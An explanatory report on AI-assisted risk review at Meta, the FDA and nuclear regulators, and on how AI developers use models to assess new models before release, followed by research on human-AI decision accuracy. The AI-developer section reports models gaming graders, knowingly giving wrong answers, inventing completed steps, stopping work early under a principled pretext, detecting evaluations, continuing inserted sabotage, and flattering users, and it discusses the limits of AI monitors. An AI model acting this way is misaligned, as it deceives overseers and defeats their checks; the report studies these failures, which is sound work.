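The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, opposes any use of AI to review products before release. In EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI reproduces the patterns in its training data. They say a model trained on Meta's past reviews would learn the company's past threshold for approval and miss new risks, the ones an assessment most needs to find. They add that a good assessment must consider who will use a product and in what social setting, as well as how it works.

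The worry about past approvals is convincing if Meta trains its model on them, but Sherman describes rules that people write. A language model can raise a concern that appears in no earlier review if someone asks it an open question about the product, so the claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. A fixed questionnaire is much less likely to bring out such a concern.

Some of EPIC's evidence also counts against human reviews. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji conclude that no AI risk assessment can override the priorities of a company's leadership. That seems right, but it also applies to human assessments, so returning to manual review would not by itself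 raise the standard.

### Fewer reviewers and a "first pass"

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100, while Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gives no figure. Both rely on Business Insider, which obtained a memo from Protti about moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process. The affected roles included product risk program managers, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. With fewer specialists, Meta has less staff time for the cases its system refers to a person, which gives it a reason to refer fewer.

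Meta's fullest account of how it uses AI in product reviews is Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, published in March 2026. Protti writes that AI now fills in parts of the review documents in advance, finds the applicable legal requirements and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases AI does "a first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Manual processes are to be used only as a fallback.

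Catching a problem while the code is still being written helps because a team can fix it more easily then than in the week of the launch. The account of double-checking is harder to assess. It could mean that an expert checks every case before launch, when the machine's mistakes can still be caught before they reach users. It could also mean that experts check only a sample afterwards, which would be closer to the audits Meta described to NPR.

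Staffing would not rule out the first. If Meta conducts 20,000 reviews a year, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, half an hour of checking per case would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time employees. Half a day per case would take fewer than fifty employees, and Meta had 75,945 in June 2025. Half an hour is enough to read a summary and perhaps follow a few links. With half a day, an expert could also question the team and try the feature. Protti does not say how long a check takes.

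He writes that "the results are clear" and that the program delivers "dramatically better outcomes". But the post gives no error rates, no comparison with the old human reviews and no count of cases in which an expert overruled the AI, so the only support for the claim of better results is the company's word. Meta may have these figures, since it says it audits automated decisions.

### What outsiders can check

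Sherman confirmed NPR's reporting on the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the public can be fairly sure that both exist, but it cannot check the 90% figure, the audits or the quality of the decisions.

The FTC and an independent assessor can see much more. Under the 2020 order, Meta must give the assessor a quarterly list of all its privacy decisions and the full reports on risky products, and the FTC can ask for copies. The assessor examines the privacy program every two years, must cite specific evidence such as sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on management's claims. An assessor could therefore sample 200 decisions that the system made alone, have experts review the products without seeing the outcome, and count the disagreements. This would provide the missing error rate, at least for privacy. However, the assessment goes to the FTC, and the order does not require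 Meta to publish it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want companies to publish their risk assessments for this reason.

The FTC (2019) majority explained in its statement on the settlement that, under the order, Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify that the privacy program complies, and that a false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. According to an FTC fact sheet, Zuckerberg must also review material privacy risks each quarter. The certifications cover the program as a whole, so they don't show that anyone examined a particular feature.

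Oversight of the settlement is also in dispute. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that only his court, and not the FTC, has jurisdiction over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. In August 2026 another court approved a separate settlement between Meta and 29 states. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* reports that, under this settlement, an independent auditor will issue public summaries of how well Meta carries out measures such as age checks and time limits for teenagers. The audit does not cover Risk Review as such, but a similar summary of automated review decisions would be feasible.

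### The FDA's assistant

The FDA, which reviews other organisations' products, launched Elsa, a language model for its own staff, in June 2025. Elsa's intended tasks include summarising side-effect reports, comparing product labels, reviewing clinical trial protocols and identifying priority targets for inspection (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). Officials said at a 2026 conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*.

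FDA staff gave mixed reports of the agency's AI tool, Elsa, from the start. Some told Al-Faruque (2025) that it was accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers (*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). In July 2025, CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes (Gizmodo, *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*), but three employees said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). One of CNN's sources said that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable".

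A handful of anonymous accounts is not enough to establish how often this happens. But The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models.

A month earlier, Walsh had been more confident, saying in Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents because the system forces it to cite them. He later clarified that this is true only when staff use it with a document library, and that otherwise it can invent things like any other language model. Forcing Elsa to cite documents is a sensible defence against invented studies, but it does much less to prevent real studies from being misrepresented. For example, Elsa could say that a drug does not harm the liver and cite a real trial that excluded everyone with liver disease.

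Walsh's other defence was that work at the FDA passes through several layers of staff, so nothing goes out without "a lot of eyes" on it. This helps if the later readers check the sources. If they read only the previous person's text, they may all edit its style without noticing that a reference is invented.

In May 2026 the FDA (2026) released Elsa 4.0 and moved more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform, HALO. Staff previously had to upload documents to Elsa, but the agency is now connecting it directly to the data. For example, Athni says a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant could search earlier submissions, clinical evidence and reports of faults in similar devices at once.

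A reviewer who uploaded twelve documents knew what the summary was based on. But if Elsa finds the documents itself, it can miss an old fault report and still write a fluent answer. The FDA states that its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because a reviewer would have to repeat the search by hand to verify that it missed nothing.

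The agency also has fewer people to do the verifying. Athni notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Walsh has left, as have the acting chief information officer and the commissioner who promoted Elsa. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that these departures have raised questions about the future of the agency's AI program, though the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

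FDA officials have cited an accuracy of 98% for AI-assisted redaction, which means blacking out confidential passages before the agency releases a document, but that figure doesn't cover summaries of side effects. The US Government Accountability Office's November 2026 review of the agency's IT planning, GAO's *Strategic Plan*, mainly concerns goals, metrics and the management of IT investments. A limited search found no published evaluation of Elsa's accuracy. The complaints of 2025 may also be out of date, since the FDA has replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. Outsiders have no way to tell whether the new model is better or worse.

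### A warning from nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have used AI less, so discussion there mostly concerns what could go wrong. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers what happens when AI summarises safety evidence, checks it against requirements or flags anomalies for a regulator's staff. He acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited and argues mainly from aviation, medicine and missile defence.

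His most useful point is that a nuclear review, which can last months or years, gives people time to get used to a tool that is usually right. They check less and lose practice, and each assumes that a colleague has looked at the evidence. The ample time should still protect the review from snap judgments, and several layers of staff examine a case and must justify their conclusions in writing.

If 95% of a tool's findings are correct and its errors are independent, a reviewer who carefully checks 30 findings in a month has about a 21% chance of seeing no errors. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the chance is 74%. The better tool makes fewer mistakes, but most of its careful reviewers will conclude after that month that checking it is a waste of time. Stein therefore thinks it matters more whether anyone will catch the AI's error when it comes than whether the AI will make one.

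He proposes that for findings that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer form a first judgment before seeing the AI's output. He also proposes that staff regularly do some reviews without AI, and that managers insert deliberate errors to see whether reviewers notice them. He notes that US nuclear regulators already have detailed guidance on how people work with automation, but it covers the plants they regulate, not their own reviews.

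AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further and opposes any use of generative AI in nuclear licensing, because even minute errors can compromise safety. Human reviewers also make errors, so the case for a ban depends on whether AI-assisted reviewers would miss more errors than reviewers working without AI. Stein's inserted errors would be one way to test this before a regulator relies on the tool.

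### How the cases differ

The last column of the table shows what Stein recommends, since AI-assisted nuclear review is not yet widespread.

| | Meta's Risk Review | The FDA's Elsa | Nuclear review, as Stein proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | The product team, with AI filling in some documents | The applicant and people who report side effects or faults; Elsa can increasingly search the files itself | The applicant, with links from each AI finding to its source |
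| What the machine may settle alone | Most cases, by NPR's account; low-risk cases under human-written rules, by Meta's | Officially nothing | Nothing that matters to safety |
| What a person must sign | The team confirms that it has met the requirements; executives certify the privacy program | Staff must verify the output; the FDA's announcement mentions no separate signature for this | A named reviewer takes responsibility for each approved finding |

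Meta and the FDA therefore risk different mistakes. If Meta's system wrongly treats a feature as routine, no specialist may look at it before launch, so the main danger is an omission error. An FDA application always has a human reviewer, but that reviewer may rely on a false summary, which is a commission error. Telling FDA staff to check citations addresses part of their problem, but it would not help with a Meta feature that never reaches a reviewer.

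The source of the input also matters more at Meta than at the FDA. An FDA reviewer can compare an applicant's claims with fault reports from other people, but Meta's instant decision starts from the answers of the team that wants to launch. AI now fills in some of the documents too, so both the decision and the product description it is based on may come from AI.

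## How do AI developers use AI to judge whether a new model can be released?

Like Meta and the FDA, AI developers have AI read the evidence first because people cannot read it all. But here the system being assessed is also an AI model, often closely related to the one reviewing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its process in detail in system cards, which report the tests and reasoning behind a model's release. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows that Anthropic used AI in nearly every part of the safety review.

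A large part of the card is an *alignment assessment*, an investigation of whether the model behaves as its developer intends or, for example, deceives users, helps with crimes or hides what it can do. Anthropic reports that its experts spent over a hundred hours on the assessment and inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did). But the company also sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training alone. Reading 300,000 transcripts in a hundred hours would leave 1.2 seconds for each.

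### Summaries of training

The training transcripts come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a *grader*, which may be a program or another model, scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers look at these transcripts early because they have little other evidence about a new model.

Claude Opus 4.7, the previous model in the series, summarised the sampled transcripts with tools that also summarise summaries. It then scored each summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. Because Opus 4.7 scored the summaries rather than the transcripts, a worrying detail that a summary left out could not raise the score. A researcher who used the scores to choose what to read would probably never open that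 transcript.

The method found something that people would probably have missed. According to Anthropic, about one training episode in 1,000 showed Opus 4.8 working out what might please a grader, at odds with what the task was meant to achieve. A person reading 300 random transcripts would have only a 26% chance of seeing even one such episode. Sometimes the model guessed what the grader wanted and gave that answer, even though its own reasoning had shown the answer to be wrong. Anthropic calls the speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training, since the model may prioritize appearing to succeed over succeeding.

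The reassuring results are weaker evidence. Anthropic saw no clear deception unrelated to the task at hand and no sign of unexpected coherent goals, but how much this proves depends on how often Opus 4.7 overlooks such things. The company has done some testing of its training monitors. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it withheld from general release, a correction specifies that staff red-teamed one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole. (To red-team a system is to try deliberately to defeat it.)

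Anthropic has since enlarged the sample. According to its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), it used layered summaries to inspect more than a million training transcripts and found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A larger sample makes rare behaviour easier to find, but it doesn't help find behaviour that the summarising model always misreads.

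### The behavioural audit

Training tasks seldom include a user planning a fraud, so Anthropic tests how a model handles such cases with an *automated behavioural audit*. An investigator model receives one of about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand, and tests how the assessed model behaves. The investigator can play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the assessed model works on a real but isolated computer. A separate judge model then scores the assessed model on several dozen dimensions, such as whether it deceives the user or cooperates with misuse.

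Two AI investigators worked through the whole list for Opus 4.8, running about 2,600 investigations in total. One was Mythos Preview, and the other was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did much better than Opus 4.7 and about as well as Mythos Preview. Switching investigators never reversed a statistically significant difference between models. The audit also found that Opus 4.8 still occasionally helped with extreme misuse, including simulated attempts to develop biological weapons.

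None of these scores alone determines whether a model is released. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic asks whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. The audit mainly helps answer the first question. Staff combine its results with evidence from training, trial use inside the company, experience with earlier models and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. They then judge the overall risk, and for Mythos Preview they judged it "very low, but higher than for previous models".

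A bad result may therefore lead a developer to put a condition on the release instead of refusing it. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 despite the remaining misuse and relies on safeguards outside the model to deal with it. This decision resembles the invented panel's "approve, with monitoring" and depends on safeguards that the alignment assessment mostly does not test.

The audit is also too small to rule out very rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, there would be a 77% chance that 2,600 independent sessions contained no example. The investigators improve these odds by deliberately provoking bad behaviour, but they can provoke only the kinds that their scenarios make possible.

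The model may also detect that it is being tested. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various sessions were to be synthetic, it easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones. Anthropic calls this concerning because such simulations are its best tool for predicting behaviour in many high-stakes settings. The model identified sessions built on actual coding work less easily. Anthropic is also somewhat reassured by an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness and its behaviour changed only modestly.

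### A model reviews the draft

Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section, a step it calls an experimental source of additional assurance. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and could send other AI agents to look into particular points.

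The prompt asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with those discussions and judge whether the draft misrepresented anything material, left out important concerns or fell short in some other important way. It told the model to ignore typos and minor mistakes. Anthropic said it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information, details that would draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims it could not substantiate, but otherwise preferred to be as transparent as possible. It also asked for a short opinion it could publish.

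The resulting review called the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and reported no false statements and no evidence of omissions in bad faith. It noted that the draft gave a prominent place to the speculation about graders, the trend that had worried staff most. But it named three gaps:

- The draft concluded that this speculation had not affected the model's outward behaviour. It should have acknowledged more clearly that no evaluation tests specifically for *training-gaming*, which means behaving in whatever way seems likely to score well in training.
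- Staff had discussed a pattern in which the model stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and there was reportedly evidence from inside the model that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft treated the feedback from trial users and this internal evidence in separate sections without connecting them clearly enough.
- One claim concerned transcripts from late in training. The reviewer recommended confirming that someone had checked it on the version Anthropic was going to ship, across the relevant kinds of task.

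Anthropic replied that the review was broadly reasonable. It agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but did not respond individually to the other two points. The published key findings still state that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without the qualification the reviewer asked for. Someone who reads only the key findings will see this conclusion but not learn about the missing test, which is mentioned a page or two later in the review.

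This check is useful because nobody outside the company can compare the card with the internal discussions. However, it only covers whether the card matches what staff had discussed, so it would miss a risk that nobody had noticed. A favourable review is therefore much stronger evidence that the card is honest than that the model is safe.

Anthropic also had to tell Mythos Preview not to read earlier reviews. Without this instruction, the model found material about its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar review. A copied review can look like independent confirmation, especially since most of its sentences could plausibly apply to any honest card. The instruction works only if the model follows it. Blocking the model's access to the earlier review would be safer, though it would take more work if staff had discussed that review in many channels.

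The Opus 4.7 review raised broader concerns. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Mythos Preview noted that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, that questions about test awareness remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. One of the open questions was serious because suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness had increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving it. When a reviewer sees a near-final draft, most of the work is done and a delay would be awkward, so the review is more likely to change the published account than the release decision.

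In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again included a review by Claude. In July, Mythos 5 reviewed the draft system card for Opus 5 and found two main shortfalls. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that it can pass on their claims to users without verifying them. The draft also understated how often, according to internal measurements, the model made confident claims and later retracted them.

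These omissions were substantial, and a company might be tempted to leave the second uncorrected. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study settings with several agents and develop new measures of overconfidence. The published section on trial use lists overconfident claims, "often followed by theatrical retractions", but gives no figures for them.

The review of the Opus 5 draft ends with "We made revisions in response to this review." Mythos 5 included this sentence in the text it suggested for publication, so it wrote the sentence before Anthropic could have responded. Anthropic may well have made the revisions, but a reviewing model's statement about what people will do next is not evidence that they did it.

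### Twenty-four hours before internal release

The decision to let a company's own staff use a new model usually gets less attention than a public launch. Anthropic allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company worried the model might be misaligned and act against it from inside its systems, so it introduced the 24-hour review described in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

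For that day, only a small testing group could use the model, and nobody could use it in the internal tools that let a model act on its own. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran the automated audit and gave the model a week's worth of real coding requests from staff, then monitored the results automatically. Security specialists tried to get it to steal important cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The findings were combined into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

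The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. It also found that the model sometimes invented steps it had not completed or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Wider internal use began on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic found the worst behaviour only after the 24-hour review, by monitoring internal use of the model. It observed a few dozen significant incidents in that use, nearly all with early versions. The company gives several reasons why the review missed the worst behaviour. An automated investigator has trouble simulating the very long working sessions in which the problems arose, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts. Limiting access to a small group also limited the variety of tasks, and the short deadline led testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

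Anthropic now describes the exercise as "a coarse go/no-go check" and plans to repeat it with rehearsals and more tests in realistic working conditions. It still believes that Mythos Preview has no significant coherent misaligned goals, so the team may have been right about its main question. But monitoring after the release did more to reveal the model's faults than the review before it, and a leader who read "no evidence of coherent misaligned goals" could easily have expected fewer incidents than there were.

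Anthropic later decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this, so people made the decision without a threshold that dictated it.

### Claude models judging Claude models

The table shows how much of the Opus 4.8 assessment depended on other Claude models, and what people did at each step.

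| Task | Reviewing model | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise and score training transcripts | Opus 4.7 | Researchers read summaries and related transcripts |
| Conduct the audit's investigations | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 | People wrote most of the scenarios |
| Score how well the model follows its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave | Opus 4.7 | Staff chose 40 areas to test |
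| Look for deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous capabilities | Mythos Preview | A researcher read 5 of 780 transcripts |
| Review the draft assessment | Mythos Preview | Anthropic replied in the card |

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that agreement among such closely related evaluators may reflect shared assumptions, and that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. It does not conclude that the model is unsafe. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports an earlier concern from the forecaster Peter Wildeford that Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic at least gave the main evaluation jobs to models other than the one being evaluated.

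The search for deliberate underperformance shows why the objection matters. Mythos Preview scored 780 transcripts for signs that Opus 4.8 was holding back, and a researcher read the five that exceeded a low threshold. None showed clear deliberate underperformance. Reading those five guards against false alarms but not omission errors, because any examples of underperformance that Mythos Preview does not recognise would be among the other 775 transcripts.

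Anthropic has tested its models for one kind of bias, which is favouring Claude when rating transcripts for safety. It told the models that each transcript came from either Claude or another developer's model. Anthropic found no measurable favouritism in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 gave supposed Claude transcripts higher scores, by at most 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. This bias is small, but Opus 4.7 is also the model that scored the training summaries.

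But the experiment only measures favouritism towards a name. A much weaker Claude model wrote all the transcripts, so the test does not show whether two strong Claude models overlook the same faults. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with the constitution scores, where a model may do well because it reasons about situations the way its grader does.

Using models from several developers as judges is a better response. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a smaller audit with Petri, a public tool that Anthropic originally released. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as investigators. Those two and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every transcript. Opus 4.8 did better than the other publicly accessible models on nearly all six measures.

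This makes it unlikely that Claude models' leniency towards each other explains the good results. However, the published figures are averages of the three judges' scores. If two judges gave a transcript 1 out of 10 for misaligned behaviour and the third gave it 7, the average would be an unremarkable 3. The transcripts the judges disagree on most would be good ones for people to read.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.8, using tests it chose itself. It had the model act as a research agent inside an AI company, looked for sabotage of safety research, and found no spontaneous attempts. When testers inserted earlier steps in which the model appeared to have begun sabotage, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. The institute advised caution because its scenarios were limited and artificial, and because Opus 4.8 could tell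 real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

Outside testers like these bring their own questions, but they usually see a version of the model, not the company's internal records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by committing the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors but is not legally enforceable.

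An embedded evaluator with access to raw transcripts and internal discussions could do for outsiders what Mythos Preview did for Anthropic. Anthropic set a modest precedent when it promised to show some external reviewers the redacted passages of its risk update for Mythos Preview and ask them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The value of the new pledges will depend above all on whether the evaluators see evidence before the release and can publish an unfavourable opinion without the company's consent.

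### When testers are uneasy and the numbers are good

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows that a release can go wrong even when people notice a problem. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger or impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a limited trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so they had no test result to support their concern. OpenAI relied on the positive signals and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch,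 even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good.

The trouble at OpenAI came from metrics in general, not from an AI-written risk summary, but Anthropic has to weigh similar evidence. Early users' complaints about Opus 4.8 included overconfidence, argumentativeness and mild sycophancy. Anthropic notes that some of this feedback doesn't fit its quantitative measurements, but concludes that none of it importantly contradicts the picture from its evaluations. Anthropic may be right, since a few users' impressions can easily mislead, but OpenAI would probably have written something similar about its testers before the launch. When impressions and measurements differ, it would help to ask which measurement would have detected the reported problem, and whether anyone ran it.

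In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The reported reason was that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders cannot tell from this how often the model strayed or whether people or other models judged the tests.

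## Do reviewers decide better with AI assistance?

Meta, the FDA and Anthropic all keep human reviewers and expect AI to help them. Researchers have tested whether AI improves people's decisions in many other fields, usually by comparing people who have AI assistance with people who don't. A fair test also needs to measure the accuracy of the AI alone, to show whether people improved on its answers or made them worse.

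### Human, AI, and human with AI

Suppose a company tests a reviewing model on 1,000 past cases with known answers. The model is right in 88% of them, and reviewers working without it are right in 75%. Reviewers who see the model's recommendation are right in 92% of the cases where the model is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is therefore 0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.40, or 85.8%.

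| Correct decisions | 880 cases where the model is right | 120 cases where the model is wrong | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 880 | 0 | 880 |
| Reviewers alone | 660 | 90 | 750 |
| Reviewers with the model | 810 | 48 | 858 |

The second row assumes that unassisted reviewers do equally well in both groups of cases. They may do worse on the 120 cases if those are hard for everyone.

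The first row shows that the reviewers made the model's decisions worse overall. They corrected 48 of its mistakes but overruled it in 70 cases where it was right. A company that compares only the last two rows will miss this and report a gain of almost 11 percentage points.

*Complementarity* means that human and AI together are more accurate than either alone. To achieve it here, the reviewers would have to correct at least 71 of the model's 120 mistakes, or 59%. This gets harder as the model improves. If the model were right in 950 cases and the reviewers still overruled it in 8% of those, they would introduce 76 errors and could correct at most 50.

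The reviewers also do worse with the model's help in the 120 cases where it fails, which is where the company needs them. They decide 48 of these cases correctly with its help and 90 without it. If these cases include a chatbot that teaches children to hide skipped meals, and most of the cases the model gets right concern button colours, the company might reasonably prefer the unassisted reviewers despite their lower average accuracy.

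### What the experiments show on average

The best starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured all three accuracies. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

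People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). On average, the experiments resemble the invented company, in that AI assistance helped people but fell short of complementarity.

The average covers large differences between tasks. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they created a text, an image or something similar, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 measurements, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A panel's choice between "approve" and "withhold" is the less promising kind of task, while writing a risk summary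 with a model is closer to the more promising kind.

The result depended even more on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which people used an AI with 73% accuracy for two tasks. People identified birds correctly in 81% of cases alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews in 55% of cases alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

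A release panel doesn't clearly belong to either group. The reviewing model is probably better at finding a suspicious conversation in 4,000 pages, while the child-safety specialist is better at judging what the conversation means. This is a reason to divide the work between them, but only three of the experiments had set such a division in advance. The average result of those three was positive but far too uncertain to prove much.

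The meta-analysis also left out tasks that people or AI cannot do alone, such as reading all the logs by Friday. For that task, even a mediocre summary might well be more useful than the fifty or so pages that the panel would read without one. The comparison with AI alone is also less useful where a company cannot let the AI decide, for legal or ethical reasons, though it would still show how much accuracy the company gives up by having people decide.

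Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The other experiments cannot show whether people with AI did better than the AI alone.

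AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another developer checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors. Finding no errors in a sample of 30 is still compatible with errors in nearly 10% of papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models may make similar mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 result, which did not depend on this process, is therefore reassuring.

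*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In colonoscopy, however, AI that marks suspicious spots during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez concludes that AI has helped clinicians with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended reasoning, although the evidence on reasoning comes from one trial. Deciding whether to launch a chatbot for teenagers involves both, because the panel has to detect risks, which a flag can help with, and then judge what the evidence as a whole shows.

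### A judge with a risk score

Most of these experiments used invented or past cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial with real ones in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, predicts whether the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula uses the scores to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

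The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the assessment in each case, to compare the judge's decisions with and without it. They analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the recommendation in roughly three in ten cases. Seeing the assessment raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

The formula alone would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did, and it was not clearly better at identifying people who would commit new crimes. The judge alone was clearly better if requiring bail unnecessarily is weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as releasing someone who then commits a crime. With equal weights, the data do not show which was better, but no weighting that the researchers tried favoured the formula.

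The pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that a judge who is better than the formula should have gained from seeing its score. There was no gain, possibly because the judge already had much of the information in the score. A reviewing model that has read logs nobody else has read may have more to add.

The trial also faced the *selective labels problem*, as every release panel does, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore could not measure the judge's error rate, but they could measure how the assessment changed it.

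To see why, imagine 1,000 arrests with the assessment and 1,000 without it. Randomisation makes the groups similar, so about the same number of people in each, say 700, would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 500 of these people without the assessment and 520 with it, so the number who face cash bail unnecessarily falls from 200 to 180. If the unknown number were 720 instead of 700, the figures would be 220 and 200, but the difference would still be 20.

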